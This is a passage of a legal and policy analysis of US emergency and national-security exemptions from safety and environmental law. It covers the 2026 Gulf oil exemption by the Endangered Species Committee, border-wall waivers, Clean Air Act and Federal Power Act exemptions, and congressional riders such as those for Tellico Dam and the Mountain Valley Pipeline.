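This is good evidence that losing Gulf production would hurt the military, but much weaker evidence that production was about to stop. The Maryland court had cancelled one opinion, and the same groups were challenging the next one there. But that court had delayed its order until a replacement was ready, and the Louisiana court had not cancelled anything. Kranz and Mergen argue that no cancellation appeared imminent, and that judges can already consider disruption when they choose a remedy. A ruling two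 months after the vote supports them. Judge Amit Mehta ordered the Interior Department to reconsider a Gulf lease sale but declined to cancel it, because of the delays and costs that would follow (Farah 2026, *Judge sends Interior back to work on offshore oil lease sale*).

Hegseth answered that he did not have to wait for the harm to occur. He gave two further grounds and wrote that each was enough by itself. The first was that milder court orders would divert officials from approving permits and lead to stricter rules. The second was that uncertainty about future lawsuits was beginning to discourage investment.

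These additional grounds are far broader because they would support an exemption even if nobody expected a shutdown. Any safety law that people can enforce in court will lead to some lawsuits, take up some officials' time and make some investors nervous. If those effects are enough to justify an exemption, a defence secretary could exempt almost any industry that supplies the armed forces.

The evidence for these claims is also thin. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, Hegseth supported the claim about uncertainty with one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit. NRDC points out that offshore oil production reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025, during the litigation. A couple of hours before the vote, Trump told countries short of jet fuel to buy it from the United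 States because "we have plenty".

The wording of section 7(j) helps the government on who decides, because it requires the Secretary's finding rather than proof that would satisfy a judge. It also does not require the harm to be imminent. But the Secretary must find the exemption "necessary", and an exemption that merely makes production more convenient or lawsuits less likely would not seem to meet that standard.

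The government also argues that the committee did not have to follow the usual procedure. The committee concluded in its order that the words "notwithstanding any other provision" free it from the application requirements and the ordinary standards. It must be right about the four criteria, because members who are required to grant an exemption cannot also be required to refuse it when the criteria aren't met. It is less clear that the committee can skip the hearing and report, because it could complete both and still grant the exemption. The government replies that those steps exist to process applications, and nobody had filed one.

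The committee went further and wrote that the phrase covers every other provision of the Act. Yet it still relied on some of those provisions. It granted the exemption under section 7(h), used another subsection to permit harm to protected animals, and cited section 7(n), on judicial review, to limit where opponents could sue. The order would fit better with a narrower reading, in which a finding overrides only the provisions that would prevent the committee from granting the exemption. On that reading, the rules on mitigation and public meetings might still apply.

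### The challengers' case

The Center for Biological Diversity, NRDC and a coalition of environmental challengers each sued in Washington. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, has published the coalition's complaint. The challengers' arguments overlap, and some fit the text much better than others.

One objection is that nobody applied for the exemption, and the Secretary of Defense is not among those who may request an ordinary one. But section 7(j) refers to "any agency action" and does not mention an application, which favours the government. Kranz and Mergen treat the lack of an applicant as a reason to doubt that anyone needed the exemption. BP said it had not applied for an exemption for Kaskida, and reports indicated that neither the American Petroleum Institute nor any individual operator had asked for the committee's help.

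The coalition also argued that there was no irreconcilable conflict between drilling and the whale. The Fisheries Service had found a way for the programme to continue, and in 1992 the committee refused to exempt 11 timber sales because they had similar alternatives. The government can answer that section 7(j) does not require the committee to look for alternatives.

The objection is stronger when tied to the word "necessary". Hegseth did not claim that companies could not comply with the whale measures. If they can comply and still produce oil, they need an exemption only as protection against a possible court order, and the challengers call that threat speculative.

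Kranz and Mergen add that earlier military exemptions were directly connected to military work. President George W. Bush exempted Navy training exercises from a coastal protection law after a court had restricted them. In 2004 Congress let the Secretary of Defense exempt "military readiness activities" from the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The Gulf exemption, by contrast, protects private businesses from lawsuits that might indirectly affect military fuel.

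This is persuasive as a criticism of policy, but the comparison also helps the government, because Congress knew how to limit an exemption to military activities and did not do so in section 7(j). Hegseth could also cite an offshore drilling statute in which Congress linked oil and gas development to national security.

The coalition also argued that the committee can exempt only a particular agency action, not a set of unspecified future activities. The government has a reasonable answer, because the Fisheries Service had reviewed the whole programme as one action. But a biological opinion can be revised, and in October 2022 the bureaus reopened their consultation with the Service because of new information and changes in the programme. The exemption has no end date, and agencies no longer have to reopen consultation if the whale's condition worsens or drilling moves into riskier water.

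The Center for Biological Diversity also argued that a video stream from a closed room did not count as a public meeting. The government cannot easily use section 7(j) to excuse the closed meeting, because an open one would not have prevented the committee from granting the exemption. Even so, it is hard to see what the challengers would gain by winning this point. Kranz asks what remedy a court could offer if the committee must reach the same result the second time.

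Section 7(j) overrides only the Endangered Species Act, so agencies must still follow the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. They can skip this study for an exemption decision only if an earlier study discusses the effects on the species. NRDC notes that the government's August 2025 study examined a single representative lease sale, not an exemption for the entire Gulf programme.

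### Which protections remain

The committee wrote that the protective measures already in the programme "shall continue to be implemented", but it is unclear who could enforce them. The Harvard program points out that the measures came from consultation under section 7, from which the activities are now exempt. One possible answer is that a company that ignored the measures could fall outside the exemption and face the Act's ordinary penalties, because the committee defined the exempted activities as including them.

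The committee also left unclear which measures it meant. In its explanation, it referred to those "described in the agency action" that the Fisheries Service analysed. That action was the programme as the bureaus had proposed it. The Service had found that the programme was likely to jeopardise the whale, so it devised the alternative. Elsewhere the committee referred to measures described in the Service's opinion, which could include the alternative.

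If the narrower description is correct, the committee kept the precautions that the Service had judged inadequate and dropped the additional ones meant to make up for their shortcomings. Hegseth wrote that the exemption would not materially increase the risk to protected species, because the programme's own measures would remain. That claim is hard to reconcile with the jeopardy finding unless the alternative also remains.

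Nearly three weeks after the vote, the Fisheries Service insisted that federal rules still protected the Gulf's species, while some environmentalists told E&E News that they did not know which protections were left. *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that represents the industry, advises operators that they could ask agencies to reconsider permit conditions that protect species, but may wish to wait before relying on the exemption.

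The committee must specify mitigation measures when it grants an ordinary exemption, but it decided that it did not have to in this case because there was no applicant to carry them out. It added that the measures already in the programme would satisfy the requirement if it did apply. But it named nobody to pay for them and required no annual reports.

### In the courts

The Center for Biological Diversity sued on 18 March, two days after the meeting notice, and asked the federal district court in Washington for a temporary restraining order to stop the meeting. The court refused on 27 March, reasoning that it probably lacked jurisdiction and that announcing a meeting was probably not a final decision that anyone could challenge.

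The vote produced a final decision, but the challengers were still in the wrong court, because section 7(n) sends challenges to the committee's exemption decisions directly to the courts of appeals. NRDC argued that this rule covers only decisions the committee makes under section 7(h), after a hearing and on a formal record, and that a challenge to a decision based on section 7(j) belongs in a district court. But the committee had stated in its order that it was acting under section 7(h).

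The district court agreed with the government that only the courts of appeals could review the exemption and dismissed three challenges, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). The groups had 60 days to appeal that ruling.

Meanwhile, the exemption had ended the Maryland case over the 2025 biological opinion. On 25 June 2026 the judge ruled that the challenge was moot, with no live dispute left to decide, because the committee had exempted the activities in question (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’*). The judge did not endorse the science in the biological opinion (Jones 2026, *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*).

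Hegseth had named this lawsuit among the threats to Gulf production. The exemption removed that threat before the court could decide whether the Service had again underestimated the danger to wildlife, or what remedy would do the least damage. Kranz and Mergen had objected to this, writing that the administration was pre-empting the courts. They also thought it was taking over a role that usually belongs to Congress, which has itself changed how the Act applies to particular cases. In 2011, for example, Congress ordered the gray wolf removed from the endangered species list in Montana and Idaho, but it had passed no such law for the Gulf.

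Environmental groups and oil and gas interests also filed petitions in the courts of appeals, some in Washington and some in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The petitions all ended up in the Fifth Circuit, which let the American Petroleum Institute join the case but refused the Center for Biological Diversity. The environmental groups then asked to withdraw their petitions, and the court agreed.

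The remaining petitioners are oil and gas interests, and the American Petroleum Institute has joined the proceedings. The federal government is defending the order, and no environmental group is a party. On 6 January 2027, the court will hear argument on whether the committee can require mitigation measures as a condition of an exemption.

The petitioners can point out that, under the Act, the committee "shall grant" the exemption notwithstanding the Act's other provisions, which may leave it no power to add conditions. The government can reply that Hegseth's finding described a programme that included protective measures, so the committee granted exactly what he had found necessary. If the petitioners win, a national security exemption could remove a species' protection under the Act without replacing it.

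No court has decided whether a finding under section 7(j) removes the need for the hearing and report, whether the committee may exempt an entire programme with no end date, or whether fear of litigation can be a reason of national security. Courts also haven't decided whether they may examine the Secretary's reasons. The government may argue that Congress left that judgment to him alone, and courts are often reluctant to question the executive's factual claims about national security. *Challenging Hegseth's National Security Gambit*, a post on the blog Legal Planet, describes a legal challenge as difficult but not impossible.

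The environmental groups may not get another chance to raise these questions about the Gulf. The 90-day deadline for petitioning a court of appeals passed around the end of June 2026, so if an appeal against the Washington dismissals fails, new petitions would probably be too late.

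## Emergency waivers granted by a single official

Hegseth's finding decided the outcome in the Gulf, but six officials still had to meet and vote before the exemption took effect. Three other American laws let one person set aside safety requirements by signing a document. The Secretary of Homeland Security can waive any law to build border barriers faster. The President can exempt factories and power plants from limits on toxic air pollution. The Secretary of Energy can order a power station to keep running even if doing so breaks environmental law.

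Until 2025 no President had used the air pollution power, and energy secretaries had used theirs mostly during storms and heatwaves. The second Trump administration has used all three powers often. In September 2026 the Secretary of Energy lost a case over his orders, which Congress had left open to ordinary court review. The Secretary of Homeland Security, whose waivers Congress shielded from most lawsuits, has done much better in court.

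### Border barriers

The waiver power that Barron and Rakoff thought might be the biggest of its kind originally covered only two laws. In 1996 Congress ordered 14 miles of fencing near San Diego and allowed the Attorney General to waive the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act to get it built. President Bill Clinton said when he signed the bill that his Attorney General would try to comply with both laws anyway, according to Nicol (2025) in *The Lawless Border Wall*.

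By 2005 about three miles of the planned 14-mile border barrier were still unbuilt. The Border Patrol wanted to cross a canyon on an earth bank 180 feet high, above one of California's last intact estuaries. The state's coastal commission had rejected the plan under a coastal protection law that the waiver did not cover. Congress responded in the REAL ID Act by extending the waiver power from two named laws to "all legal requirements". The Secretary of Homeland Security, who had taken over the power, may now issue any waiver he finds necessary, in his "sole discretion", for "expeditious construction" of barriers and roads. Opponents can sue only for alleged violations of the Constitution. A year later Congress raised the planned length of the barrier to about 700 miles, and the waiver power applied to the longer barrier too.

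Secretary Michael Chertoff soon used the waiver power to override a court order. In 2007 Judge Ellen Huvelle halted construction of a border barrier beside the San Pedro River in Arizona. She reasoned that illegal crossings were not new, so the government could not easily show that taking time to study the environmental damage would cause a problem. Nine days later Chertoff waived the laws she had relied on, and construction resumed. The environmental groups that had sued then argued that Congress could not constitutionally give the Secretary so much power. Huvelle disagreed because the power applied only to barriers in places where the Secretary claimed that illegal entry was high. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

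He also used it against other parts of the government. In February and March 2008 the EPA and the Interior Department told his staff that their environmental studies for new stretches of fence were inadequate. On 1 April he waived the laws that required the studies, along 470 miles of border. The first waiver, in 2005, had listed eight laws, and the longest of the 2008 waivers listed 37, according to Ohio State University's *DHS waivers*.

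Chertoff said he remained committed to protecting the environment. But an internal document from his department, dated 11 days before the waivers, recorded that once an earlier waiver was in place at San Diego, officials decided there was "no further need to continue with resource mitigation". An ordinary exemption from the Endangered Species Committee would have required mitigation. The coastal commission had predicted severe damage at San Diego. The finished earth bank sent more sediment and rubbish into the estuary, and floods reached private land that had previously stayed dry.

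Waivers have become more frequent since 2025. Secretary Kristi Noem had signed seven by late August of that year, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *DHS issues waiver for border wall in Texas* (2025). On 15 October her department published nine, which AILA's *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall* (2025) lists by sector. The findings in the waiver notices are worded much alike. In a notice of 16 December, the Department of Homeland Security (2025) declared that the El Centro sector in California "is an area of high illegal entry". Two days later it published the same sentence about El Paso.

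Repeated wording proves little by itself, since an official who applies one test to many places will naturally use the same words, but it matters more when the places differ. In May 2026 Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, used the same sentence in a waiver for the Big Bend sector in west Texas, a remote region that includes a national park (Department of Homeland Security, *Determination Pursuant to Section 102*, 2026). Mullin cited more than 89,000 arrests there over five years, but Big Bend has fewer arrests than any other sector on the southern border. He also wrote that the administration had "delivered the most secure border in history", and then that the need for barriers was "acute and immediate".

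His waiver covers more than thirty statutes, including the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. It has no expiry date and requires no mitigation. As filed for publication, it describes the project area as running east to a point about 60 miles west of where it starts. The error may be harmless, but somebody at a public hearing would probably have noticed it.

An environmental group, a river guide and a group that looks after a historic church challenged the Big Bend waivers. On 2 October 2026 Judge Kathleen Cardone ordered construction to stop. She later explained that the waiver power applies only in areas of high illegal entry, and that the department had exceeded it by waiving laws in the sector with the least illegal entry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects*. The project also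 records that Mullin issued another waiver, for El Paso, on the day Cardone blocked the Big Bend waivers.

The plaintiffs had to present their case as a constitutional one. They relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts look for clear authorisation from Congress for certain especially significant agency actions. On 9 November the Supreme Court let construction resume, with one justice publicly dissenting. The Court reasoned that the plaintiffs were in fact arguing that Mullin had exceeded the statute, which is not a constitutional claim. FOX 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall construction to proceed, pauses injunction* reports that the Court therefore considered the government "exceedingly likely to prevail" on its argument that Cardone had no power to hear the claim. The order is temporary and will lapse if the Court declines to take up the case.

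In defending the project, the government told the Court that the injunction was costing nearly half a million dollars a day that it could never recover. It also argued, according to Reichmann in *Court clears way for Trump boarder wall across wilderness area*, that a gap of more than 300 miles would become a "dangerous magnet" for cartels as other routes closed. The second argument is a sensible reason to build before crossings rise, but Congress wrote "areas of high illegal entry", and a place that may see many crossings later does not obviously qualify.

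The Court also gave weight to Congress's decision to let the Secretary waive conservation laws. The justices wrote that this decision showed "a clear preference for expeditious border construction" over the harms the plaintiffs described (quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to resume border wall construction*). That is a fair point as far as it goes, but Congress made the decision for areas of high illegal entry, and if the Court's reasoning holds, no judge can check whether a place qualifies.

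The waivers can also affect people's safety. Presidio, a Texas town of about 3,200, relies on levees for protection from flash floods, and the government plans to put 30-foot steel panels on top of them. When the town's development district asked for details, officials refused to give them, citing national security. In August 2026 Judge Reggie Walton called the residents' concerns "understandable" but let the project continue, according to AP's *A federal judge lets DHS proceed with a border wall* (2026). He thought it clear that Congress had not meant to limit the Secretary's power.

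Public opposition has at least slowed the work. According to Cyprus Mail's *Supreme Court allows Trump border wall at Big Bend National Park* (2026), the administration paused construction in Big Bend in August after criticism from both parties, although it has since signalled that it will resume.

### Toxic air pollution

The Clean Air Act power looks much narrower. Under section 112, the EPA limits how much mercury, ethylene oxide and other hazardous pollutants industrial plants may release. The President can exempt a plant from one of these standards for up to two years if he determines that the technology to meet it is "not available" and that an exemption is in the interests of national security. Engineers can check whether the technology is available. No President used the clause in the 55 years after Congress wrote it, but Trump used it seven times in 2025, according to NRDC's *A Free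 Pass to Polluters*.

Companies asked for exemptions by email. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, drew on 3,000 pages of these emails and counted more than 180 exempt facilities. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (2026), reported that there were 202 by October 2026, in 39 states and Puerto Rico, and that about 3.3 million people lived within three miles of at least one.

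Trump granted most of these exemptions by industry. One proclamation covered 68 coal-fired power plants, nearly a third of the country's total, according to court papers and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. Another covered 40 plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, about 45 per cent of all such plants. A third covered nearly a quarter of the chemical plants subject to a 2024 rule. He also exempted all eleven American plants that make coke, a coal-based fuel used in steelmaking, and the entire industry that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore.

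A blanket exemption can be justified if the required technology does not exist, because then no plant in the industry can install it. According to a complaint published by Earthjustice (2025), Trump determined that the technology for coke plants did not exist "in a commercially viable form" that would let them comply by the deadline. This reading is partly reasonable, since a device that works only in a laboratory is no use to a plant that must meet a standard next year. But "commercially viable" also depends on cost, and a President who can treat expensive technology as unavailable can exempt almost anyone.

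The claim is harder to defend for the sterilisers. The groups suing over their exemptions say that the necessary equipment is widely available and already in use at many of the exempt plants, and that Trump offered no analysis of any of the 40 facilities. If they are right about the equipment, a plant-by-plant review would have led to many of the requests being refused, as Lujan's sale-by-sale review did in Oregon.

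The national security findings are broad too. Trump justified the taconite exemption by the need to maintain steel capacity and keep the country's infrastructure ready, according to Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025). Like Hegseth's argument about fuel, this reasoning would cover most of heavy industry, though Trump left earlier emission limits on the plants in place. According to the same commentary, a President who uses the clause sidesteps the EPA's technical judgment about what plants can achieve.

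The two-year limit may not ensure that exempt plants eventually comply. The steriliser plaintiffs point out that the EPA is working to repeal the standard they are challenging the exemptions from. If it succeeds before the exemptions end, the plants will never have to meet that standard. The plaintiffs argue that Congress prohibited the EPA from delaying a standard in this way while reconsidering it, and that the President is using the exemptions to avoid that prohibition.

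It is unclear how far courts can review these exemptions. Environmental groups have sued over the coal, chemical, coke and steriliser exemptions. In January 2026 the government asked a judge to dismiss the chemical case, as Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al* records. The government argued that the court could not review the President's decision, and that the groups had not shown an injury from each of the 50 exempt facilities. If courts accept the second argument, a President could make an exemption harder to challenge as a whole by adding plants, because few groups have members near all of them.

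### Power stations due to close

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate or deliver power in wartime or when he determines that "an emergency exists". The cause may be a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating facilities, fuel or water, "or other causes". He can act without notice, a hearing or a report, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. He must follow environmental law only as far as is practicable, and a company that has to break such a law to obey him is immune from penalties, so an order to run a plant in effect waives any pollution rule that conflicts with it.

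The Niskanen Center, a think tank, notes that in 2015 Congress limited these orders to 90 days when they conflict with environmental law. The Secretary can renew them as often as he thinks necessary.

Between 1977 and 2024 the Department of Energy issued 21 emergency orders, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane, a flood or extreme cold. A hearing would have been pointless because the crisis would have ended first. In the last two years the department has issued 61 orders, and it has used the power to keep seven plants open past their planned retirement dates.

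The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was the first. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years arranging to close it and replace its output. According to the D.C. Circuit in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the state's utility commission and the regional grid operator had both approved the plan. On 23 May 2025, about a week before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered that the plant stay available for 90 days.

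He renewed the order four times, for 450 days in all. In the first order he found an emergency in parts of the Midwest "due to a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities", and other causes (quoted in Department of Energy, *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, 2025). His finding in the August renewal was almost word for word the same (Department of Energy, *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, 2026). In December the Department of Energy used this wording again for the Centralia plant in Washington state, which is on a different grid some 2,000 miles away.

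The department argued that demand is rising while reliable plants close, and that grids increasingly depend on wind and solar power. It told the court that Congress had defined emergencies broadly and left the choice of response to the Secretary, and it dismissed the challengers' proposed restrictions as "nonexistent limitations", according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*. The words "or other causes" give this argument some support. The worry about demand is also reasonable, and an official has to act before a blackout to prevent it.

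Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the environmental groups, answered that a driver who sees a red light ahead first uses the ordinary brake, not the emergency brake, Canary Media reports. States and grid operators already plan for future demand, and they had planned for Campbell's closure.

On 11 September 2026 all three judges agreed with the challengers. They held that section 202(c) covers only a risk to the electricity supply that the department itself must respond to immediately because the states cannot or will not act in time. The danger may be years away. For example, a failing nuclear plant could qualify three years before a serious outage if only prompt federal action would prevent it.

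Campbell did not come close to this standard. Wright had relied on an industry reliability assessment, but it had found that the region had adequate resources for peak demand. He had not specified how severe a shortfall might be, or when and where it might happen. The department later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, which the judges considered even further from an emergency.

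The Energy Department's own regulations also weighed against its use of emergency authority. They define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity. When the department adopted them in 1981, it wrote that its orders could not replace "prudent utility planning", according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

The ruling directly cancelled only the first Campbell order and did not require the plant to close at once. Lawsuits over the other plants had been awaiting the ruling. The department had until 10 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to intervene.

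### How the powers compare

| | Border barriers | Toxic air pollution | Power stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1996 immigration act, section 102, as amended | Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | President | Secretary of Energy |
| Trigger | Construction of barriers or roads in an area of high illegal entry | A standard that plants lack the technology to meet | War or an electricity emergency |
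| Required finding | The waiver is necessary for expeditious construction | The technology is "not available" and an exemption serves national security | Outside wartime, an emergency exists; the order must best meet it and serve the public interest |
| Duration and renewal | No expiry date in the May 2026 Big Bend waiver | Up to two years | 90 days if the order conflicts with environmental law, with unlimited renewals |
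| Conditions | No mitigation required in the Big Bend waiver | Taconite plants must still meet earlier limits | Follow environmental law as far as practicable |
| Judicial review | Constitutional claims only | Disputed in pending cases | Ordinary review; a court cancelled the first Campbell order |
| Use | Seven waivers signed by August 2025; nine published in one day that October | 202 facilities by October 2026 | 21 orders in 1977–2024, 61 in the last two years; seven plants kept open |

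The best reason to let one official decide is speed, which matters when a hurricane has just knocked out a grid. That reason is much weaker when the deadline has been known for years. Campbell's owner had announced the closure long in advance, and the EPA sets compliance dates when it issues a standard. Such cases left time for a hearing, and Congress could have reserved the faster procedure for events that leave no time for one.

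Whether a court can apply the definition of an emergency seems to matter more than how carefully Congress writes it. The Energy Secretary's emergency power has the loosest wording, since it includes "other causes", but judges held him to the ordinary meaning of "emergency". The phrase "high illegal entry" is at least as definite. Cardone applied it and ruled against the government, but the Supreme Court then concluded that she probably had no authority to do so.

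Border waivers can remain in force for years without an expiry date to make officials reconsider them. In February 2025, contractors began clearing land in south Texas under waivers from Trump's first term. Wright did have to revisit the Campbell order every 90 days, but he kept reaching the same conclusion, and he predicted that the emergency would probably continue "in subsequent years". A drafter could cap the number of renewals or require new evidence for each one.

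Short orders also tend to expire before a court can rule on them. The first Campbell order had expired more than a year before the judges cancelled it, and the challenges to its four renewals were still pending. By then keeping the plant open had cost $259 million, which Consumers Energy wants to recover from customers in 11 states, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*. Customers may have to pay even though the challengers won, as The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) had warned. The plant had also released about 2,000 tons of sulphur dioxide by the end of June 2026. Its owner is immune from liability for anything it did to comply with the order while it was in force.

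Repeated renewals may eventually help create the shortage that officials cite to justify them. The D.C. Circuit's judges pointed out that a plant running under an emergency order can push down the prices that generators earn for being available. Investors then have less reason to build new plants.

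## Exempting a project through a rider

Congress can exempt a project from any safety statute by passing another law. It doesn't need to cite an emergency, which the Energy Secretary had to do to keep the Campbell plant open. But a bill about a single project is unlikely to get time for debate, so supporters usually attach the exemption to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

### Why must-pass bills attract riders

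If Congress fails to pass its annual spending bills, parts of the government shut down. If it fails to raise the limit on federal borrowing, the government may be unable to pay its debts. Failing to pass the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets policy for the armed forces, would be less immediately dangerous, but Congress has passed it every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A legislator who objects to one clause in such a bill must decide whether to vote against the whole bill because of it. The President faces the same choice, because he can only sign or veto a whole bill. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had let him cancel individual items.

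A separate bill normally goes to the committee that specialises in its subject. That committee can hold hearings, question the people who would gain or lose, and rewrite the text before the full chamber sees it. A rider can avoid these steps because it moves with the larger bill, and the members handling that bill may know little about the rider's subject.

They also have little time. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee considered about 70 amendments and several grouped packages in one 14-hour session, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Its Senate counterpart prepared its own version in a week of closed meetings (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). Leaders of the two chambers then negotiate a final text, which members usually have to accept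 or reject as a whole.

Specialist committees still have some influence at that stage, because leaders ask a committee's chair to agree before adding a clause on its subject. In December 2026 three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China needed the approval of Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, to go into the final defence bill. A chair can therefore block a rider or let it through without a hearing.

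### The rules that can stop a rider

A *point of order* is a member's objection that a bill or amendment breaks the chamber's rules. The House forbids general spending bills from including clauses that change existing law. If a member objects to such a clause in time and the presiding officer agrees, it is removed. The House also requires amendments to concern the same subject as the bill.

Both rules work only if somebody notices the clause, and the majority can waive them in advance when it votes on the terms of debate. The Senate has a similar rule for spending bills, which a majority can also get round. It generally lets senators offer unrelated amendments to other bills. Neither chamber's rule on spending bills covers the defence authorisation bill, which sets policy but does not itself provide money.

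The *Byrd rule*, named after Senator Robert Byrd, is harder to escape. It applies to budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority, without the 60 votes otherwise needed to end debate. Without some limit, a majority could use reconciliation to pass almost anything. The rule lets a senator object to a clause that has no effect on spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. The parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, recommends whether the objection is valid. The Senate needs 60 votes to keep a clause that breaks the rule.

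Drafters usually respond by tying the policy to money. For example, a condition on a federal grant may pass the test where an outright ban on an activity may not.

### How Congress exempted Tellico

The Endangered Species Committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam in January 1979. On 18 June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered an amendment to that year's energy and water spending bill in a nearly empty House. The members present agreed to skip the usual reading aloud and adopted the amendment by voice vote in less than a minute. Because it changed existing law in a spending bill, a single point of order could have stopped it, but nobody raised one.

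The Senate did know what the clause was for, and in July it voted 53 to 45 against exempting the dam. The House insisted on the exemption, and in September the Senate accepted it by 48 to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill on 25 September, saying he did so with regret, and the Tennessee Valley Authority closed the dam's gates two months later.

Congress had directed the authority to finish and operate the dam notwithstanding the Endangered Species Act "or any other law". This was much broader than any exemption the committee could have granted, since the committee can exempt projects only from the Endangered Species Act. Cherokee plaintiffs sued to stop the reservoir from flooding graves and sacred places, but a federal appeals court held in 1980 that Congress had overridden every statute that would have blocked the project. The court also rejected their claim under the Constitution's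 protection of religious freedom.

The exemption did not address the committee's finding that the dam was a poor investment. When Congress took the risk of exempting the dam, no one knew that snail darters lived in other rivers. Biologists later found those populations, and the government removed the fish from the list of protected species in 2022.

### Wolves, a pipeline and a cockpit alarm

Later riders differ in what they override and in how much they leave for the courts.

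The 2011 wolf provision changed an animal's legal status rather than exempting a particular project. In 2009 the Interior Department issued a rule ending federal protection for wolves in Montana, Idaho and parts of neighbouring states, while keeping it in Wyoming. Judge Donald Molloy cancelled the rule in 2010 because the Endangered Species Act did not allow the department to protect only part of a wolf population listed as a unit. Senator Jon Tester of Montana and Representative Mike Simpson of Idaho then put a clause in the spending bill that became law in April 2011. It gave the Interior Secretary 60 days to reissue the same rule, regardless of other laws, and barred courts from reviewing it. Montana and Idaho held wolf hunts that autumn.

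Congress went further for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a 303-mile gas pipeline from West Virginia to Virginia. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had repeatedly cancelled the project's permits. In 2022 it also rejected the wildlife agency's opinion on the danger to two fish, the Roanoke logperch and the candy darter. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia championed the pipeline, and in June 2023 its supporters got a clause into the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which suspended the limit on federal borrowing and averted a default.

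In that clause, Congress declared that completing the pipeline was in the national interest, approved the federal permits the pipeline already had and ordered the Army Corps of Engineers to issue the rest within 21 days. It also took away the courts' power to review those permits, even in cases already under way. Anyone challenging the clause itself had to do so in the D.C. Circuit. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia proposed an amendment to remove the clause, but the Senate rejected it. The pipeline began carrying gas in June 2024.

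Boeing's case is closer to a conditional exemption from a board. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed an aircraft safety law as part of a spending bill in December 2020. The pilots in both crashes had faced several warnings at once. The law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless it had an alerting system that helps crews see which warning matters most. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked such a system, and Boeing was not going to get them certified in time.

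Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions of the 737 would be safer if the cockpits worked alike. Relatives of those killed in the crashes opposed any exemption. Supporters first tried to add one to the defence bill. When negotiators left it out, supporters moved it to the year-end spending bill, which became law two days after the deadline. The clause lifted the deadline for aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law, including both models. In return, Congress required new and existing MAX aircraft to have a better system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air and a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings.

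These conditions compensated passengers for the lost requirement, as mitigation would under the Endangered Species Act. Congress can attach such conditions to a rider but, unlike the committee, it doesn't have to. The Tellico clause had none, and the pipeline's supporters won approval of permits that were still in dispute.

### How far courts allow it

Courts have put few limits on such exemptions, as long as Congress makes its intention clear. Congress did so in the 1979 rider by naming the dam and setting the Act aside, which it had not done in the funding votes at issue in *TVA v. Hill*.

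When a lawsuit is pending, Congress may change the law that the court must apply, but it may not leave the law unchanged and tell the court who wins. This principle goes back to *United States v. Klein* (1872), and it is very hard to apply to a rider written for one dispute.

*Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) concerned logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lived. After environmental groups sued under several statutes, Congress used a 1989 spending bill to set temporary rules for the forests. The bill directed that following those rules would satisfy the laws at issue in two lawsuits, which it identified by name and docket number. The Ninth Circuit considered this an order to decide the cases for the government. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that Congress had replaced the old legal standards with new ones and left judges free to decide whether a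 timber sale met them. The Court added that Congress may change substantive law in a spending bill as long as it does so clearly.

In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a law that went further, although Congress had passed it as a separate bill, not a rider. David Patchak had sued over the government's decision to hold land in Michigan in trust for a Native American tribe, which built a casino there. Congress then ordered federal courts to dismiss any case about that land. The government won 6–3, but only four of the six justices in the majority agreed that Congress had changed the law by removing the courts' jurisdiction. The other two relied on the government's immunity from lawsuits. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the dissenters that Congress had in effect decided the case itself.

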